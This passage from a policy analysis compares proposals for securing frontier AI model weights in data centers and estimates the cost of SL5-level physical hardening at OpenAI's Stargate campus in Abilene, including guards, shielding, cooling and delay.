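| Nevo | Up to the most capable states | Pilot sites, then full-scale secure data centers | Largely government | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA test teams | Left open |
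| IAPS | Rises to sophisticated states | Supply chains and leaking signals; building rules still to be written | Government for research, owners for compliance | Not specified | Possible through purchasing and export rules |
| Foundation for American Innovation | States and sophisticated insiders | NIST's high-impact controls, with additions | Owners | Not specified | No |
| American Security Project | States, extremists and insiders | Federal baseline without details | Government and owners | CISA would coordinate; no inspector named | Incident reporting, and possibly baselines |
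| NIST SP 800-239 | States, criminals and insiders | Almost none | Owners | Nobody | No |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Attackers on the computing platform | None for the building | Platform suppliers | Not specified | No |
| Security Industry Association | Set by each owner's risk assessment | General principles | Owners | Nobody | No |
| Comer and Young | States | Few staff, few materials, no outside network | Owners | Not specified | No |
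| S. 5601 | Insiders, spies and thieves | Reports on vetting and access controls | Suppliers | The Pentagon receives reports | Yes, if enacted |

Inspection is the weakest part of most proposals. Only Nevo names outside teams that would try to break in, and no proposal describes an independent inspector who would visit during construction, while the shielding is still visible.

The proposals are also less independent than their number in the table suggests. Asher Brass Gershovich co-wrote both the IAPS report and RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, and Bennett Tomlinson wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's analysis before co-writing NIST's draft. Nevo led RAND's original study, and Comer works at RAND. Shared expertise probably makes the proposals more consistent, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

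### Ways to make owners comply

The government can attach security conditions to its own purchases without regulating the whole industry. S. 5601 would cover suppliers whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million, if the supplier or the developer of the model it uses spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. The bill would require suppliers to report on their defenses but would not set a minimum level of protection, so a supplier with weak defenses could comply by describing them accurately.

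Purchasing rules also give the government limited leverage. The Vanguard USA reports that the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers in 2025, which is small compared with the cost of a large campus. A developer could also harden only the site that serves the Pentagon and leave other copies of the same weights in ordinary data centers.

Export conditions give the government more leverage abroad, because a foreign data center may be unable to get enough advanced chips without US approval. IAPS proposes using export licenses to discourage owners from buying Chinese components. The Commerce Department included security conditions for data centers in a January 2025 rule on AI chip exports, but announced in May 2025, before most of the rule took effect, that it would withdraw it. Export conditions don't apply to data centers in the United States,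 where much of the current construction is.

Licensing would cover domestic sites as well. A regulator could refuse to let a site operate until it passed an inspection, as with nuclear plants. None of the proposals in the table includes licensing. It would require a new law and an agency with inspectors who understand both server halls and state-level attacks, so it would likely be the slowest option to set up.

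IAPS suggests that a recognized standard would help companies show insurers how secure they are. An insurer could then charge less for a well-guarded site or refuse to cover a poorly guarded one. But insurers care about the losses they cover, and much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people. Many policies exclude war, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks. Insurance therefore gives companies more reason to guard against fire and burglary than against OC5 operations.

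In *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development*, Newman argues that industry experts should develop standards by consensus and governments should then cite them in permits and contracts. Newman writes that technology changes too quickly for legislation to specify engineering methods, and gives the example of racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. Engineers would settle the details, while governments would decide where the standards apply. Without a government requirement, though, the competitive pressure that Nevo describes remains.

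### The case for waiting

Experts still disagree about whether SL3 is enough to stop a state, and Thiergart and colleagues say new evidence may change their requirements. A government that made the SL5 draft mandatory now could force owners to build expensive features that a later version drops.

A mandate may also produce little real security. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* (2026) describes an audit of 21 federal agencies subject to new data center requirements. Only four had fully addressed the requirements for information and physical security. GAO reviewed policies, procedures and plans and interviewed officials, so even a good result wouldn't have proved that the buildings were secure.

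The deadline for data centers that the agencies run themselves was January 14, 2026, and the requirements expired on September 30. GAO made no recommendations to the agencies because no requirements remained to enforce. The case shows that a mandate can fail when it is short-lived and nobody tests the result. It is weaker evidence against a rule with lasting inspections and penalties, such as the one for nuclear plants.

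New rules could also slow construction, as the Army's warning about foreign components shows. But many projects are already late. The American Security Project cites an estimate that 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and says limited power supply is the main constraint on construction. Owners waiting for power may have time to change their designs before building.

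### Why buildings can't wait

The strongest reason to act early is that owners can't quickly refit a finished campus. Thiergart and colleagues make this argument about SL5, and IAPS makes it about data centers in general. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend building security in from the start because it costs less than fixing problems later. The Security Industry Association agrees, but it represents security companies that would profit from the extra work.

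Rules also take longer to write than some data centers take to build. Congress passed the law behind the GAO audit in December 2023, and the law's main deadline came about 25 months later. xAI says it built the first version of Colossus in far less time. If a government waits for experts to agree on how to stop OC5 and then spends two years writing a rule, many of the data centers the rule is meant to protect will already be running.

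A government could avoid both problems by initially requiring only what owners can't easily add later. For a large AI campus, these requirements could include:

- a structure with enough space and strength for shielding around the halls that may hold weights
- separate routes for the cables and pipes that serve those halls
- transformers placed well away from public roads
- photographs of walls and trenches before workers close them
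- access for an outside inspector during construction

Owners could decide on phone bans, guard numbers and staff vetting later, because they can change these without rebuilding. The proposal would still cost money at sites that never need SL5, and some owners would object to letting an inspector in. But it wouldn't require anyone to decide now whether SL3 is enough. NIST's planned companion work on perimeters and buildings would be a good place for such a list, if it is published before owners finish designing their next campuses.

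## Cost and feasibility at gigawatt campuses

Hardened walls, shielding and cable routes have to be in the plans before construction starts, so an owner needs an early estimate of their cost, which depends heavily on the size of the site. OpenAI's first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, is a good test case because it is new and outsiders have tracked its construction closely.

### Stargate Abilene in figures

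| Feature | Figure |
|---|---|
| Power | 824 megawatts (MW) for computing, about 1.2 gigawatts in total |
| Buildings | Eight, each with about 103 MW of computing and 500,000 square feet |
| Site | 4 million square feet of floor on more than 1,000 acres |
| Accelerators | About 400,000, if every building matches the first |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion, or $3.9 billion per building |
| Permanent jobs | 57 or 357, depending on the source |
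| Building time | 29 months from land clearing to full operation |

Most of these figures come from *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, in which the research organization Epoch AI combines satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 1, 2026. Oracle, which owns the chips that OpenAI uses there, had confirmed in September that six were running.

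The total power figure comes from TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* and presumably includes cooling. The first two buildings probably total 980,000 square feet, although TechRepublic gives that figure for each. Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) puts the whole complex at 4 million square feet, which fits Oracle founder Larry Ellison's description of half a million square feet per building.

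Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported 57 permanent jobs in January 2025. Four months later, TBPN Digest's *Inside Stargate* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg report, gave 357. The two figures may cover different phases or employers. Even 357 is a small number for a site this expensive, so a guard force that adds little to the site's cost could still change the makeup of its workforce.

The capital cost for Abilene is a modeled figure. For two other Stargate sites, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects $53 billion for 1,400 MW, and its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects $32.5 billion for 857 MW. All three estimates, including Abilene's, come to about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch applies one rate everywhere and that the estimates are not independent. TBPN Digest puts Abilene much lower, at $12 billion, probably because it leaves out most of the chips.

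### What the published estimates cover

Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding" but doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure. Abilene already cost tens of billions without SL5 protection. His figure therefore covers the whole data center, and an owner can't tell from it how much would go to security.

The American Security Project calls for an additional $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses across the United States by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion for computing. The security spending would equal 0.4 percent of the computing investment. The figure is based on a property adviser's general guide to data center costs and isn't tied to any of RAND's levels, so it is little help in judging whether the defenses would stop a state.

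*Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025) reports that physical protection gets 5 percent or less of a typical construction budget, and sometimes under 1 percent at the largest companies. An older rule of thumb was 1 to 1.5 percent. Dunton runs a security firm, and the Security Industry Association published her paper with outside sponsorship, so author and publisher both gain if owners spend more. The construction budget she uses covers land, buildings, power and cooling, but not servers. Five percent of a $12 billion construction budget would be $600 million. Applying the same percentage to Abilene's full $31.2 billion would greatly overstate current practice.

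None of these estimates prices the step from an ordinary gigawatt campus to SL4 or SL5.

### An open estimate for Abilene

Guards are the easiest cost to calculate. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock needs 4.2 people at 40 hours each, or about five with leave and training. Thirty posts need 150 people, who cost $22.5 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each, including equipment and overhead.

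By the same arithmetic, keeping a nuclear plant's minimum of ten armed responders on duty takes 50 people and costs $7.5 million a year. Thirty posts is a generous assumption by comparison, although a plant also employs other guards and Abilene covers far more ground. The right number depends on how long a site's barriers delay an intruder.

The remaining prices in the table are assumptions, and their ranges are wide because few owners have built anything similar. They cover five years, a plausible working life for the chips. The number of racks is based on 72 accelerators per rack.

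| Item | Calculation (range in brackets) | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF-style construction and room shielding | 4 million sq ft × $500 extra ($200–1,000) | $2.0 billion | $0.8–4.0 billion |
| Shielded racks | 5,600 × $100,000 ($50,000–250,000) | $560 million | $280 million–1.4 billion |
| Filters on power lines | 824,000 kilowatts × $200 ($100–500) | $165 million | $82–412 million |
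| Guards | 30 posts (10–60) | $113 million | $38–225 million |
| A second technician in every building on every shift | 40 people (20–80) × $200,000 a year | $40 million | $20–80 million |
| Hardware idle while it waits for repair | 1.6% of $31.2 billion (0.05–4.9%) | $500 million | $16 million–1.5 billion |
| Total | | $3.4 billion | $1.2–7.6 billion |

The middle estimate is about 11 percent of Abilene's capital cost, and the full range is roughly 4 to 25 percent. Either end is unlikely, since every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction. The 1.6 percent idle share comes from the earlier repair example, in which racks are opened once a month.

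The construction premium has by far the largest effect on the total cost. Raising it from $200 to $1,000 per square foot adds $3.2 billion, while increasing guard posts from 10 to 60 adds less than $200 million. An owner who wants a better estimate should get a contractor to price one shielded hall before refining the number of guard posts.

There is some reason to expect a lower cost per square foot than for a typical SCIF, because most SCIFs are offices and meeting rooms, and small rooms have more wall area relative to their floor area. A square room of 1,000 square feet with a 10-foot ceiling needs about 3.3 square feet of shielded surface per square foot of floor. A single-story hall of 500,000 square feet with a 30-foot ceiling needs about 2.2, a third less. Doors and alarms also cost less per square foot in a large hall, but heavy power and cooling connections raise the cost.

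Walls also outlast chips. If the same halls house two generations of accelerators, each generation bears half of the construction premium.

SL4 looks much cheaper on this basis because RAND explicitly doesn't require a SCIF-like building at that level. Without the construction, rack and filter rows, even 60 guard posts and 40 extra technicians would cost about $265 million over five years, less than 1 percent of the capital cost. The true figure is higher, since an SL4 site would still need separate rooms, device searches and some protection against eavesdropping. But most of the physical expense appears to come from moving from SL4 to SL5.

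The estimate leaves out several things that SL5 requires, including special accelerators, new software, supply chain inspections and shielded offices for researchers. It also leaves out the cost of delay, which may be larger than any item in the table.

### Three designs

An owner could harden all of Abilene, harden only the halls that hold weights, or leave the campus as it is and build a small secure facility elsewhere. The comparison below uses the same unit prices. It assumes the weights fit in one of the eight buildings and the separate facility has 20 MW of computing, enough for almost 10,000 accelerators.

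| | Whole campus | One building | Separate facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected computing | 824 MW | 103 MW | 20 MW |
| Construction, racks and filters | $2.7 billion | $340 million | $66 million |
| Guards and technicians, five years | $153 million | $118 million | $43 million |
| Idle hardware | $500 million | $62 million | $12 million |
| Total for security | $3.4 billion | $520 million | $120 million |
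| Left exposed | Outdoor power and cooling; copies of the weights at other sites | The same, plus everything in the other seven buildings | The model during training; every copy outside the facility |

Hardening the whole campus gives the developer the most freedom, because any hall can run the protected model. It also puts the most people under the strictest rules. Technicians who maintain ordinary customer services would need the same vetting as those who work beside the most dangerous model. An attacker who only wants to stop the work could still target the electrical transformers.

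Protecting one building costs about 1.7 percent of the campus's capital, but this approach saves money only if the weights can stay in that building. When a model trains across several buildings, every accelerator involved holds part of it in memory, and TechRepublic reports that the Abilene halls share a single network designed for such training. A developer training its most capable model on all 824 MW would need to harden all eight buildings, so protecting one building suits a Weight Enclave for internal research much better than a campus-wide training run.

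Shrinking the protected area barely lowers the cost of guards, because the campus fence stays the same length. At the separate facility, guards make up almost a third of the security cost even with only ten posts. The owner also has to buy that facility, for about $760 million at Epoch's rate, unless it can move chips from elsewhere.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that run trained models, and concludes that owners could build them today with proven technology. In 2024, by contrast, RAND thought SL5 as a whole was out of reach. The 2026 design relies on strict separation between parts of the system, data diodes (devices that let data flow in only one direction), and mathematical proofs that critical components follow their specifications.

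RAND achieves this by accepting heavy restrictions on software changes, connections and who may enter, much as in the design by Comer and Young. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They could protect a finished model whose theft would be disastrous, but the model would have to be trained elsewhere.

Building on a guarded government site might save some of the fixed cost. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) rated 17 Department of Energy sites along with several private sites and retired power plants. Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, was among the best, as was Stargate itself. The study is about electricity, so a high rating doesn't mean that Pantex has spare guards or room inside its fence.

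### Finding and clearing the staff

The Next Web (2026) argues that clearance, rather than chips, constrains AI clouds that handle classified work, since both the building and its staff need approval. Higher salaries help only partly, because employers can't speed up government investigations.

Vetting the staff at one campus looks like a burden that a company could plan for. If Abilene has 357 permanent staff and SL5 adds 150 guards and 40 technicians, the operator has to vet 547 people. If 15 percent of them leave each year and 70 percent of candidates pass, it has to vet about 117 candidates a year to replace them. At an assumed eight months per person, almost 80 candidates would be in vetting at any time. Abilene's first building took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, so vetting would finish before opening if hiring began before the building was half finished.

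Location makes hiring cleared technicians harder. TBPN Digest reports that Crusoe, which is building the Abilene campus, brought in construction workers from across the country because the city of 129,000 couldn't supply enough. Cleared technicians are scarcer than electricians. An operator may have to pay them to move, and a competitor could hire them away once they are cleared.

Thiergart said in 2025 that US clearance processes are too slow for the AI industry, and that getting top engineers to move to the desert would be extremely hard. Remote offices in Red Zones make the move unnecessary, but each one needs its own walls, guards and vetted staff, which the $3.4 billion does not include.

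### Getting power and heat through a shielded wall

A shielded room works only if its openings don't leak signals. In an office SCIF the openings are small, and the engineer Foerschler notes that plumbing typically isn't allowed inside the boundary. An AI hall can't follow that practice because it needs water or another liquid to carry away heat.

The scale is easy to underestimate. Almost all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so each Abilene building has to get rid of about 103 MW. If liquid cooling carried all of it and the water warmed by 10°C on its way through, the required flow would be:

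103,000,000 watts ÷ (4,186 joules per kilogram per °C × 10°C) ≈ 2,460 kilograms per second

That is about 2.5 cubic meters of water per second. At two meters per second, it would fill six or seven pipes half a meter wide, and the return flow would need the same number.

Pipes this wide are awkward for radio shielding. An empty metal pipe half a meter across can carry signals above about 350 megahertz. Shielding engineers normally block such signals with bundles of narrow metal tubes, but these slow the flow and can clog. Water absorbs part of the signal, so a plain pipe may be acceptable at some frequencies. Another option is to mount heat exchangers in the wall, so that heat crosses the shield through solid metal and the coolant inside never leaves the room. Either solution needs full-size testing before an owner orders eight buildings.

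The location of the transformers affects both the number of power-line filters needed and who has to work in the Red Zone. Delivering 103 MW takes about 1,700 amps per conductor at 34,500 volts, but more than 140,000 amps at 415 volts. Filters have to carry the full current, so fewer are needed if the power enters at high voltage and the transformers are inside the shield. But then the people who service the transformers work in the Red Zone and need the top clearance or an escort. Leaving the transformers outside keeps those workers out but requires many more filters.

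Thiergart and colleagues require every utility opening to preserve the perimeter, but they don't say how to do that on a gigawatt campus. Physics doesn't rule it out. The risk is that the first attempt runs late or fails its tests, which is a good reason to try it on a small facility first.

### Repairs under a two-person rule

At an assumed failure rate of 5 percent a year, 400,000 accelerators would need 20,000 repairs a year, or about 55 a day and around seven per building. If a repair takes two hours, a pair of technicians on duty around the clock could do twelve a day, so one pair per building is enough on average. But failures come in clusters, so the operator would need spare pairs for days with many failures.

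The two-person rule looks feasible, and the extra technicians it requires are a minor expense at $40 million. Sealing the racks between scheduled openings would cost far more, because monthly openings would leave about $500 million worth of hardware idle. An operator could save most of that by opening racks whenever two cleared technicians are available, but could then no longer treat every unscheduled opening as suspicious.

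Stopping machines after an alarm is costly too. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. Spread over five years, Abilene's capital cost is about $17 million a day. Shutting down the whole campus for one day would cost three-quarters as much as the guards cost in a year, so managers will be under pressure to keep running while they investigate. If each hall could be stopped independently, shutting down as a precaution would cost much less.

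### Refitting against building new

Turning existing space into a SCIF means building a room within a room. Foerschler writes that crews often have to strip the space to bare walls, ceiling and studs, and would probably need to replace the electrical and ventilation systems. In a working AI hall, they would first have to remove the racks.

The computing lost during a refit would probably cost more than the construction. Spread over five years, the cost of a $3.9 billion building is about $65 million a month. If a refit took six months, the idle time would cost $390 million, compared with $340 million for the walls, racks and filters. Refitting all eight buildings one after another at that pace would take four years, and by then the first chips would be close to replacement.

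A better time to refit may be when the owner replaces the accelerators. The hall is already empty then, and its power and cooling may need changes anyway, so the refit would lose little extra computing. But waiting until then would leave the current generation of chips unprotected for most of its life, which would not help a developer that needs SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

These costs support the advice of IAPS and Thiergart et al. to build security in from the start. Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* claims that a purpose-built modular unit can cost no more than a refit once the buyer counts demolition, downtime and the risk of failing accreditation. Armag sells such units, so the claim needs independent confirmation, but the items it lists are real costs that a comparison of construction bids would miss.

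New construction has its own security problem because owners open large campuses in stages, while crews are still working on site. Abilene's first building ran for about 13 months while crews finished the others. Dunton describes the same pattern across the industry, with live racks next to heavy construction, and recommends separate access zones and temporary cameras. An owner who plans only one hardened building could open it among the last, when fewer builders remain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Microsoft has partnered with Crusoe on a 900 MW site next to Abilene. Waiting would therefore help less there, since construction crews may be working near the fence for years.

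### The case that protection is affordable

Another 11 percent is a large expense, but a feasible one for a company that can raise $31 billion for one campus. Hardening a single building costs less than 2 percent, and armed guards, who tend to dominate public discussion, cost less than half a percent over five years.

The potential loss is also large. If a theft would cost the developer $34 billion, slightly more than the campus itself costs, then spending $3.4 billion on security pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft over five years by ten percentage points. The $520 million design would need to lower that chance by about one and a half percentage points. These figures exclude harm to anyone other than the developer.

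Spending 1 percent of Abilene's capital cost on physical security comes to about $310 million over five years, less than a third of the $1 billion budget of a single OC5 operation. The owner also has to defend against every method of attack, because the attacker needs only one to work.

### The case that delay is the real price

Spread over five years, Abilene's capital cost is $520 million a month. At that rate, a delay of six and a half months costs as much as the entire SL5 estimate. A developer in a close race might lose more, because a model that is half a year late may no longer be at the frontier.

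Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* reports that SCIFs typically take 12 to 18 months to accredit and that this could double. If finished halls full of chips waited 12 to 18 months for accreditation, the idle capital would come to between $6.2 billion and $9.4 billion. Self-accreditation under the SL5 Standard would avoid the government queue, and having an outside inspector visit throughout construction could also avoid most of the wait.

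These delay costs are calculated for chips that are already on site. An owner who knows about the extra work in advance can order the chips later, which avoids tying up money but still loses computing time. If the campus is waiting for a power connection, the owner may be able to build the shielding during the wait and lose almost nothing.

After the building opens, researchers who must have code tested and signed before it can run near the weights will complete fewer experiments. If that reduced the campus's output by 11 percent, the loss would equal the entire security bill. Thiergart warned that the strict compartmentalization of government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Her warning carries extra weight because she co-leads the task force that promotes SL5. However, she was arguing for new methods adapted to AI companies, and she still wants developers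 to have the option of reaching SL5.

### The figures that would decide it

| Figure | Protection is the smaller concern if | Delay or friction dominates if |
|---|---|---|
| Time that SL5 construction adds to a new campus | Well under six months | Over six months |
| Research output lost under SL5 rules | A few percent | More than about 11% |
| Share of the campus that must hold weights | One building | All eight |

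These thresholds depend on the price of shielded floor space. At $1,000 per square foot, with everything else unchanged, the cost of SL5 rises to $5.4 billion, and a delay would cost more than that only if it lasted over ten months.

On current evidence, cost alone is a weak reason to reject strong physical protection, especially SL4 or a single hardened building. The argument against SL5 for a whole campus is stronger, but it rests on schedule and productivity losses for which there are no public measurements. Epoch AI finds that campuses take a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to one gigawatt, and any delay could be measured against that baseline. Most of Anthropic's prototype work has gone into measuring how much isolated computing slows people down. Publishing the percentage slowdown would reveal little to an attacker and would do more to settle the question than another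 cost estimate.
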